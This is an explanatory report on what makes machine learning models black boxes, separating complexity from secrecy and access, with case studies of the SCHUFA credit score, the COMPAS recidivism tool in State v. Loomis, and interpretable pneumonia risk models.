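# Classifying black-box machine learning models by interpretability and access to information

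## What "black box" means

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. The phrase comes from radar research in the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. It later spread to any device, program or institution whose inner workings an observer cannot see, or has no need to see. In machine learning, people also call a model a black box when they can inspect every part of it but still cannot follow how it arrives at a result. The difference matters in practice because a model can be published and still be too complex to follow.

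### What a trained model consists of

A machine learning model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and a computer works out the details of that rule from examples. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a bank that wants to estimate the risk of a loan. The input is what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, age and home address, and the output is the estimated risk. To build the model, developers need *training data*, in this case records of earlier applicants and whether they repaid on time. They also choose a general form for the rule, such as a short sum, a decision tree or a neural network. A *training procedure* then fills in the numbers that the form leaves blank, which are called the model's *weights* or parameters.

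*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, explains how this works for a neural network. The network passes its input through layers of simple units, and every connection between units has a weight. The training algorithm takes the examples in batches, adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, and goes through the whole training set many times. Developers then measure the model's performance on test data kept out of training, since a model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Relying on a good test result still assumes that the cases the model handles in use will come from the same real-world process as the data.

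Developers choose the form of the model, the training algorithm and the data, but not the weights. Zednik traces the characteristic obscurity of machine learning to this. Because developers did not set the weights, they may not know what each one contributes. Even for someone who knows every value, the effect of any single weight is almost impossible to predict because the weights interact.

### Too complex to follow, or hidden from view

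In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that somebody owns and keeps private. Gagulic's master's thesis, *Computing the Trustworthiness Level of Black Box Machine and Deep Learning Models* (2023), also found both definitions established among researchers. Some writers merge the two, as in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020), which defines a black box as a model whose internals the observer either does not know or knows but cannot understand. This definition accurately describes usage, but it doesn't show whether disclosing the model's internals would help, which is what a judge or regulator would most want to know.

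A small model shows how much the meanings of "black box" differ. Rudin gives a complete five-line scoring system that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. A person gets points for prior arrests, for prior arrests under local ordinances and for being between 18 and 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A short table converts the total *s*, which ranges from −1 to 4, into a risk, following the formula 1/(1 + e^(1−s)). With no prior arrests, a 22-year-old scores 1, for a risk of 50.0%, and a 45-year-old scores −1, for a risk of 11.9%. The system would fit on an index card, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM, not a person, chose the lines and points. It searched over whole-number points from −10 to 10 for the combination that minimized the sum of the prediction error on past cases and a penalty for each line used.

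Now suppose a company owned this card, hid it in its software and sold only the percentages. Anyone who obtained the card could still work through it in a minute, but it would be a black box to the person whose risk it predicts. Rudin puts COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, in roughly this position, because its documentation suggests that people could follow it if its owner published it.

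Language models, the large neural networks that produce text, can be hard to interpret even when their weights are public. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, but a user can't tell from reading the weights why the model gave one answer and not another. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text in and get text back, so the model is both hard to interpret and closed to inspection.

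| | Outsiders can see the model | Outsiders cannot see the model |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can follow it** | A published points score | A secret points score |
| **Too complex to follow** | A downloadable language model | A language model behind an interface |

All four cells contain models, so neither property implies the other. Publishing a model moves it from the right-hand column to the left but doesn't change its row. Changing the row requires building a simpler model or finding a better way to understand the complex one. Both properties are matters of degree, which the table doesn't show. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables act together to models with only a light constraint on their form. Visibility also varies, since a developer can release a model's weights and keep the training data private.

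### It depends on who is asking

Zednik starts from a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that is relevant to explaining what it does. Anyone who calls a system opaque must therefore specify to whom.

The loan model involves at least six kinds of people. A teller enters the applicant's details, a back-office employee uses the output to decide, and the applicant is affected by the decision. Engineers built the model from records that earlier applicants supplied, perhaps without thinking about it. An examiner from a regulator may want to know whether the model discriminates. Each needs different knowledge. The teller only needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while an engineer who wants to improve the model has to find the variables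 inside it that matter and change them. If the applicant were given the model's weights, the model would no longer be secret from her, but she would understand it little better than before.

Developers can have full access to a model without understanding how it works. Winter and colleagues argue that the public is wrong to think of these models as black boxes at all. In their view, even a complex model is a white box to its developers, who can trace and reproduce every operation down to the last bit, and it is a black box to users only because somebody has restricted their access. They are right about access, but they deliberately leave interpretability out of their notion of a white box, and they concede that the number of operations can make the process as a whole impossible for a human to understand. Zednik observes that developers, who can usually read the weights, are often the first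 to ask for further explanation. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), designers with full access to the training process might still not understand how a network learns.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates Rudin's distinction in terms of people: complexity makes a model opaque to everyone, while ownership makes it opaque only to outsiders. This is a good rule of thumb, but "everyone" is probably a little too strong. As Zednik points out, what a person can find out about a complex system depends on time, money and computing power. Better methods of analysis let people find out more with the same resources.

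This report distinguishes between opacity, interpretability and access. *Opacity* is any barrier that stops a particular person from knowing or understanding how a system works, so it covers both secrecy and complexity. *Interpretability* is how well a person who can see the whole model can follow the way it turns inputs into outputs. *Access* is what a person is allowed to query, see or change, which may include outputs, internals, training data, documents or the staff who built the model.

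### The colours of the boxes

Writers have extended the metaphor to white and grey boxes but disagree on what the colours mean. In engineering, a white-box model is pure theory, a black-box model starts with no assumed form, and a grey-box model combines some theory with some data. An engineer builds a grey-box model by taking the known equation for how a furnace loses heat and estimating its constants from measurements. Auditors use "grey box" for partial access to a system's internals. Gagulic uses "Gray Box" for models so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them, and reserves "Black Box" for models about which information is missing.

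The same model can therefore be a black, grey or white box, depending on the definition. For example, a deep neural network whose weights, code and training data are all public is a black box in Rudin's first sense because it is too complicated to comprehend. It is a grey box for Gagulic and a white box for Winter and colleagues. All three classifications are correct because they use the same terms to answer different questions. A reader who applies a conclusion about "black boxes" from one paper to another can easily go wrong.

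From here on, the colours describe access only:

- *Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more.
- *Grey-box access* adds partial sight of the internals, such as the probabilities behind an output or some of the activations, which are the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output.
- *White-box access* is full sight of the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to modify the model. Gradients measure how much a result would shift if a given number in the model changed slightly.

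Auditors also speak of *outside-the-box access*, meaning information about how a model was built and is used, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. A model's complexity is separate from how much access people have to it. The downloadable language model in the table is complex but comes with white-box access. Outsiders have black-box access at best to the secret points score, even though it is simple. They often have less, because a person who receives only her own score cannot try other inputs to see what would change.

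### Trustworthiness, auditability and accountability

People usually want to see into a model for some further purpose, such as finding out whether it works. *Trustworthiness* here means that a model will behave as required in the use people rely on it for. *Auditability* means that an independent person can check claims about the model with the evidence available. *Accountability* means that an identifiable person must justify the model's decisions and answer for them.

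Researchers disagree about how much a model's trustworthiness and auditability depend on seeing inside it. Winter and colleagues hold that nobody could certify a true black box, because an examiner with only inputs and outputs would have to try every possible input to be sure of its behaviour. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses the contrary view, that people can establish a system's reliability without understanding its inner workings. Much of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. The Austrian certification procedure requires a model's performance to meet minimum requirements to a statistically significant degree, not with certainty. Outsiders can gather statistical evidence of that kind if they can run enough tests on suitable cases.

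Germany's best-known credit score shows that the three properties don't always occur together. SCHUFA, the private credit bureau that produces it, holds data on about 68 million people by its own count. Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) reports that SCHUFA kept its exact formula secret for years, officially to prevent manipulation, and ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026) reports that critics called the score a "Blackbox". In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve criteria instead of roughly a hundred. The points for each criterion add up to a total on a scale from 100 to 999, and consumers and companies see the same number. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world.

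Anyone with a copy of their own points can now check that they add up to their score. Lenders need to know whether people with higher scores pay their bills more reliably, and testing that takes repayment records for a great many people, which the list of points doesn't include. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, quotes a man with more than 300,000 euros in readily available money and no debts who felt wronged by a score of 695. His case doesn't show that the score is a bad predictor, because a score of this kind is a forecast about many people with similar entries, and the federation warns that its cases don't show how common such complaints are. But neither he nor anyone else can find out whether the score predicts well by adding up his points.

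Publishing the new formula did not guarantee that people got answers either. vzbv reports that one man wrote to SCHUFA in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. Another asked for a review and was told only that his score was correct and could not be changed. Several people saw their rating fall on the day of the changeover, although their finances had not changed, and could not find out why. This is probably partly because explaining the drop requires both the old and new formulas, and SCHUFA has published only the new one.

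Legal duties affect accountability more directly. Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what most influences its score (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). But the published score may give outsiders only a limited view of SCHUFA's scoring. Journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also runs other scoring models, including a separate one for mortgages, and that some of these are more complex (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*).

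## The COMPAS recidivism score and the causes of opacity

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool for estimating how likely a defendant or offender is to offend again. The company Northpointe, since renamed equivant, developed it in 1998. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that American agencies have assessed more than a million people with it. An assessor answers 137 questions from the person's criminal file and an interview, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 or more as high, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Northpointe treats the method for calculating the scores as a trade secret.

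COMPAS became famous in debates about machine learning, but Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that it came out of years of sociological research and is not a machine learning method. It is still a useful first case because most of its opacity seems to come from secrecy, unlike the opacity of a language model behind an interface.

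### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His background report for sentencing included a COMPAS assessment. He scored high on all three of its risk scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

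The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision. Yet the background report included an instruction that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued, among other things, that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how Northpointe weighed the factors behind it. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

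In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He had compared his case to earlier ones in which judges relied on reports that defendants never saw. The justices found the comparison imperfect, because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions with their answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, so Loomis could check the answers against his record and catch a wrong entry. But it did not show whether 12 arrests had raised his score a lot or a little, so he had no way to argue that they should have counted for less.

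The justices did limit what judges may do with COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, and may not treat them as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must also give the judge four cautions:

- The company has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores.
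- Nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population.
- Some studies raise the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The vote was 7–0 with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records. A judge learns from the first caution that the weights are secret, but this is little help in deciding how far to discount the score.

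### What outsiders could work out

Two months before the Wisconsin decision, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), an analysis that did not depend on Northpointe's cooperation. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk.

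Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis, and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that it rested on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. The dispute was partly about which error to count. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica says that the company was describing predictive values, meaning how often a high or low rating turns out to be right. ProPublica had instead looked at how many people who did not reoffend had been rated high.

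These measures can conflict. Suppose that 60% of people with a high rating and 20% of people with a low rating reoffend, whatever their race. In a group of 100 people with 50 high ratings, 40 reoffend, and 20 of the 60 who do not reoffend have a high rating (33%). In a group of 100 with 25 high ratings, 30 reoffend, and 10 of the 70 who do not reoffend have a high rating (14%). A high rating means the same risk in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one in the first group. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) explains the Broward disparity in this way, as a mathematical consequence of different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone.

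All of this required only scores and outcomes, not the formula. But ProPublica also made a claim about what drives the scores. It said that being Black was associated with a higher score even after controlling for age, criminal history and sex. To test this, the journalists had to make an assumption about how COMPAS uses age, and they sorted people into three broad age bands.

Rudin and colleagues tried to find out how COMPAS actually uses age. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the raw score for violent reoffending, before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, is a weighted sum:

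*score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation/education + w₅ × history of noncompliance*

The guide omits the weights and the method for combining questionnaire answers into the last three terms, which Northpointe calls subscales. Rudin and colleagues still found a way to test the equation. If it is right, people who were first arrested at their current age and have the lowest possible value on every subscale should have the lowest raw scores for their age. Only age should make their scores differ, so a plot of everyone's raw score against age should have a straight lower edge.

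In the Broward data the edge is curved. For the violent score, the researchers estimated that each extra year of age lowers the score by about 0.205 points up to age 22, 0.070 from there to about 34, 0.040 to about 48 and 0.026 after that. They then subtracted this age effect from the scores and used several machine learning methods to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. For the general score, the best method's typical error fell only from 0.521 to 0.506. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's age bands had probably misled its journalists.

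The finding about age is fairly solid, because Northpointe more or less conceded it. The company said its guide was an informal description that did not aim to cover transformations of variables. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues reply that this description was an equation. The other findings are less certain, because the researchers had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, and only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction. They were also surprised to find that criminal history explained little of the scores. After Northpointe told them that COMPAS counts arrests, they switched from counting charges to counting arrests and found a somewhat clearer pattern.

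Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College asked whether a tool like COMPAS needs to be complicated. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from data on 7,214 in Broward, as Bansak describes in *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?*. Participants recruited online read a short description of each defendant and predicted whether that person would reoffend. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the results. The participants' median accuracy was 62.8%, against 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants. Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. Using the seven facts shown to participants, it reached 66.6%, against 65.4% for COMPAS. It did about as well as COMPAS when it used only age and the number of previous convictions.

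When Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with volunteers in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, they got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people under others. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested the two-fact model on the same data, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The company also took the near-tie as proof that COMPAS works.

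A complicated formula may predict no better than a simple one, so COMPAS could match the accuracy of a two-fact model without being one. Better evidence that it is simple comes from Northpointe, which described it as logistic regression, according to Rudin and colleagues. But outsiders cannot settle how many inputs it has. Dressel and Farid wrote that it used 137. The company says that most of those questions concern a person's needs and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violent score alone. The company may be counting subscales while Rudin and colleagues count questions, but the published documents don't make this clear.

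### Why people cannot see how it works

Several writers have classified opacity by its causes, mainly because different causes call for different remedies. In 2016, Jenna Burrell proposed three forms: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the scale at which algorithms operate. By scale she meant the mismatch between optimization over many variables and the way humans reason. COMPAS clearly has the first form. Many defendants would also need help to read a regression formula, which is the second form. Nothing in the outside research suggests that scale is much of an obstacle.

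*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook et al., 2023) expands the list to eight sources in three groups. Architectural sources lie in the system itself, analytical sources are things people lack when they try to analyse it, and socio-technical sources come from the way people build, run and control it. The table applies this list to COMPAS.

| Group | Source of opacity | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
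| Architectural | Complexity: too many parts, or parts that interact in complicated ways | Probably minor, if it is a logistic regression |
| Architectural | Foreign representation: information in a form alien to people | No sign of it; the subscales have ordinary names |
| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | Likely for many defendants |
| Analytical | Missing tools | No sign of it; standard statistics should be enough |
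| Analytical | Lacking resources, such as time, money or computing power | Likely for defendants who cannot pay an expert |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence: relying on work that one cannot assess | Yes; judges rely on Northpointe's work |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge: nobody understands the system any more | No sign of it |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | Yes |

Mann and colleagues suggest addressing intentional concealment through legal duties, open-source software, whistle-blowing and reverse engineering. They cite COMPAS and the SCHUFA score as systems that outsiders have tried to reverse engineer. They suggest addressing complexity by simplifying the model or producing explanations that pick out what matters. Such an explanation tool would not help Loomis much as long as the formula stayed secret.

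They also propose an order for diagnosing the cause of opacity. An investigator first asks whether somebody is deliberately concealing the system, as is the case with COMPAS. The investigator then asks whether the relevant experts could understand it. If so, the remaining problem is probably that laypeople lack skills, knowledge or tools. Otherwise, the cause must also affect experts, as complexity does. By Northpointe's own description, a statistician with the weights could understand COMPAS without much trouble, so a defendant would mostly need the formula and someone to explain it.

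Concealment makes the second step of this procedure harder. Outsiders cannot show a hidden model to independent experts, so they have to rely on the owner's word or on a partial reconstruction. A company could say that its secret model was a simple regression when it was really much more complicated, and the error could go unnoticed for years. Roughly this happened, on a small scale, with the age term. The second answer for COMPAS is therefore only probable until someone independent sees the formula.

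### Which part is missing

Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, use "access opacity" for limited knowledge of how a system is structured and how it works. Its causes are designers' policies on transparency, the observer's background knowledge and the system's complexity, so the term covers much more than a lack of permission to inspect the system. They divide a machine learning system into its training sample, its training engine (the training procedure) and the learned model.

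Although COMPAS may not count as machine learning, the division into sample, engine and learned model fits it well. The sample is the data that Northpointe used to build the score and to compare defendants with one another. The Wisconsin justices understood the comparison group to be national, while Thompson testified that the trial court had no idea where it came from. The engine is the procedure that set the weights, and outsiders know little about it. The learned model is the finished formula. If Northpointe published only the formula, Loomis could recompute his score, but he still could not tell whether the people in the sample resembled him.

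Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what skilled people can know about a complex system, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others.

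Although Creel did not have secrecy in mind, her distinction helps explain the disagreement in *Loomis*. The list of 21 answers gave Loomis some run transparency, because he could check some of the data that went into his assessment. The justices treated this as a meaningful chance to challenge the score. Loomis asked for functional transparency but got almost none.

The formula would not reveal every problem either. Creel uses recidivism scores as an example of run opacity, because many of them count prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the bias is already in the data. Someone who reads only the algorithm or the code will miss it, because detecting it requires knowing how police and courts collected the records.

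Facchini and Termine describe another problem that disclosure cannot solve. *Link opacity* occurs when a model predicts something without providing enough information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind it. They have scientific research in mind, but the idea also applies to COMPAS. The weights would show how fast scores fall with age, but not why older people reoffend less or what would lead a particular person to stop. This matters because Northpointe designed the tool partly to help officials plan treatment. Their remaining category, *semantic opacity*, concerns meaning. It is probably a smaller problem here, since "history of violence" means something to a judge and an activation in a neural network does not.

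### Who could give the reasons

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of a system. With shallow opacity, the people affected by the system do not know what it does, but the party in power could find out and give a justification if it wanted to. With standard opacity, the analysts do not know either. With deep opacity, the analysts cannot know what the system might do, even after their best efforts. Müller argues that people who ask why a system turned them down usually want reasons that justify the decision, and a causal account of the computation may not supply those reasons.

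COMPAS looks like a case of shallow opacity, since Northpointe knows the formula, but it differs from Müller's example of a bank that refuses a credit card and could explain its decision if it chose to. In Wisconsin, the judge made the decision and Northpointe held the explanation. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote in their rejoinder, observes that the judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did. The judge therefore couldn't have explained Loomis's score to him, at least not from the documents available to the court.

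Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. If that is right, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections could have explained the score, and the formula was opaque to the judge and the defendant because that knowledge never reached the courtroom.

### Is "inscrutable" an excuse?

Kroll thinks that people should stop calling computer systems inscrutable, because somebody chose each system for a purpose and must have had reasons for deciding it was good enough. Outsiders can ask for those reasons and examine the goals, requirements and rejected alternatives, which Kroll calls understanding a system *intensionally*. They can also study it *extensionally*, through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. In his view, opacity comes from power relations between those who control a system and those it affects. He would call it malpractice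 to deploy a system without knowing whether it was adequate, and he thinks that describing any resulting harm as unforeseeable excuses those in control in advance.

Much of the COMPAS story supports him. The most damaging criticism of its use against Loomis requires no knowledge of the weights. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, manage and treat offenders, and Wisconsin selected it in 2012 as a tool for correctional officers. The Wisconsin State Public Defender notes that the developer of COMPAS said he had not designed it for sentencing. Loomis's background report included a similar instruction, but the prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence. By 2016 the state had not completed a validation study on its own population. Anyone could ask the officials why they considered the tool adequate, even if Northpointe never released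 the formula.

The court also treated the missing weights as a fixed feature of the tool when it required the caution about trade secrecy. Kroll objects to this way of thinking. Wisconsin was the customer, and it could presumably have asked for disclosure to defendants as a condition of using COMPAS.

Kroll's proposed remedies work less well. He concedes that information about a system's design generally does not reach the reviewers who need it, so they have to rely on inputs and outcomes. In Broward County, analysts could measure error rates this way, but they could not settle how COMPAS uses age and race, and several competent teams disagreed about it.

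The argument is also weaker for complexity than for secrecy. Kroll regards complexity as a choice too, and he notes that complex aviation systems have robust safety guarantees. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for deploying a model they cannot explain, but it does not enable them to explain it. If Northpointe released its formula, a statistician could probably work through Loomis's score within hours, whereas the developers of a large neural network already have its weights and may still be unable to explain its output. Mann and colleagues are right to distinguish concealment from complexity, even if people are to blame for both.

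But Kroll is right to worry about excuses. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) recalls Helen Nissenbaum's warning from two decades earlier that computers blur responsibility. Many people build and run a system, and when something goes wrong, people tend to blame the computer. A company, a corrections department, the writer of a background report, a prosecutor and a judge all handled Loomis's score.

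### Trust, audit and accountability when a model is secret

A secret model can still be accurate, and people can measure its accuracy without knowing the formula. The accuracy of risk scores is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. equivant cites 0.70 as the accepted standard. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed several studies of COMPAS's accuracy. New York's criminal justice agency found the predictive accuracy of the recidivism scale satisfactory in 2012. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates. California's 2010 study reported an AUC of 0.70 for general recidivism, but the violence scale was below 0.70.

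Validation results apply to a particular place and period, so each agency needs its own validation and has to repeat it. A county jail in New Mexico still uses COMPAS, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) cites changing populations as a reason to keep revalidating it. Jackson and Mendoza conducted the jail's previous validation, from 2020. They appear to be the same two people who responded to Rudin and colleagues on Northpointe's behalf.

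Secrecy is a much greater obstacle to checking individual scores. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward data with long records and very low scores. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but his score for violence was 1, the lowest possible. Someone may have mistyped an answer, part of his record may have been missing, or the formula may have produced that score from correct inputs. The researchers could not tell whether the score was an error because they lacked the formula and his answers. An auditor who had both could have recomputed the score and ruled out some of these explanations.

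A public formula doesn't prevent typing errors. In California, a clerical mistake in a very simple scoring system understated a defendant's criminal history, and he was released before trial and killed a bystander. But such mistakes are easier to find when more people can recalculate the score.

The sentencing in *Loomis* was only partly accountable. The judge had to give reasons for the sentence, and gave several unrelated to COMPAS, but nobody had to justify the score. Rudin and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for a judge to use the score sensibly. Suppose a defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme that the score ignores. A judge who does not know how many points the defendant's age or record contributed cannot tell how much weight to give the programme relative to the score. The judge can set the score aside or largely defer to it, in which case a supposedly advisory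 number largely determines the decision.

In March 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect the formula from competitors without hiding it. Publication would remove most of the opacity but, as with SCHUFA's new score, would not show judges whether the scores predict well in their own county.

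## Pneumonia risk models and grades of interpretability

In the mid-1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They had the weights of every model, so none was secret in the way COMPAS is. They still refused to try the most accurate models on patients, because they could not understand how those models reached their predictions.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a plan to admit high-risk pneumonia patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper, and it is also safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

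Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

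The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as deleting the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have rated them as low-risk for the same reason. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

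Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. The test patients came from the same data as the training patients and had received the same care, so a model scored better if it rated asthmatics as low-risk.

### How to read an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a *generalized additive model*. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so every extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, so risk can stay flat until 50 and then climb. The version they used, called a GA2M, also has terms for some pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps:

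*g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

On the left, *E[y]* is the probability of death, and *g* converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On the right, *β₀* is a baseline, each *fⱼ* is the curve for one feature and each *fᵢⱼ* is the heat map for one pair of features. To get a prediction, a reader looks up the patient's values on every graph, adds the results to the baseline and converts the total *s* back to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

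The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and describes each with 46 features. The training procedure first fit one curve per feature, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much they added to the model. It kept the 10 most useful pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

Take an 86-year-old woman with a temperature of 41.6°C, and suppose that her other terms add up to zero.

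| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline, for a risk of about 10% | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.85 |

A total of −0.85 corresponds to a 30% risk of death. Very low diastolic blood pressure can add up to one more point, which would raise the risk to 54%. A 40-year-old with no other risk factors gets −0.27 for age and has a risk of about 8%.

If the woman also had asthma, and the asthma term subtracted half a point (an invented figure), her risk would drop from 30% to 21%. A doctor who knows why asthmatics did well can set that term to zero, which restores the 30%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues centred every term to average zero across the training patients, so removing one does not push everyone's predictions up or down.

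The graphs also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve looked odd, and the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

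This readable model was also accurate. The table gives AUCs for pneumonia and for a second task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of release. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models into one that is hard to follow.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
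| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison does not include a neural network. The earlier project's network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it level with the additive model or slightly ahead. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, describes the network and the additive model as equally accurate. The additive model's lead over logistic regression comes partly from data preparation. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands for the logistic regression, and the additive model lost about 0.01 when it used the same bands.

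### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

The readmission model has 4,456 terms. Each is as easy to read as the age curve, but nobody could hold them all in mind, so it's unclear whether the model as a whole is interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people mean several different things by "interpretable" and should specify which.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Rudin gives an example even shorter than the points score for rearrest. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS.

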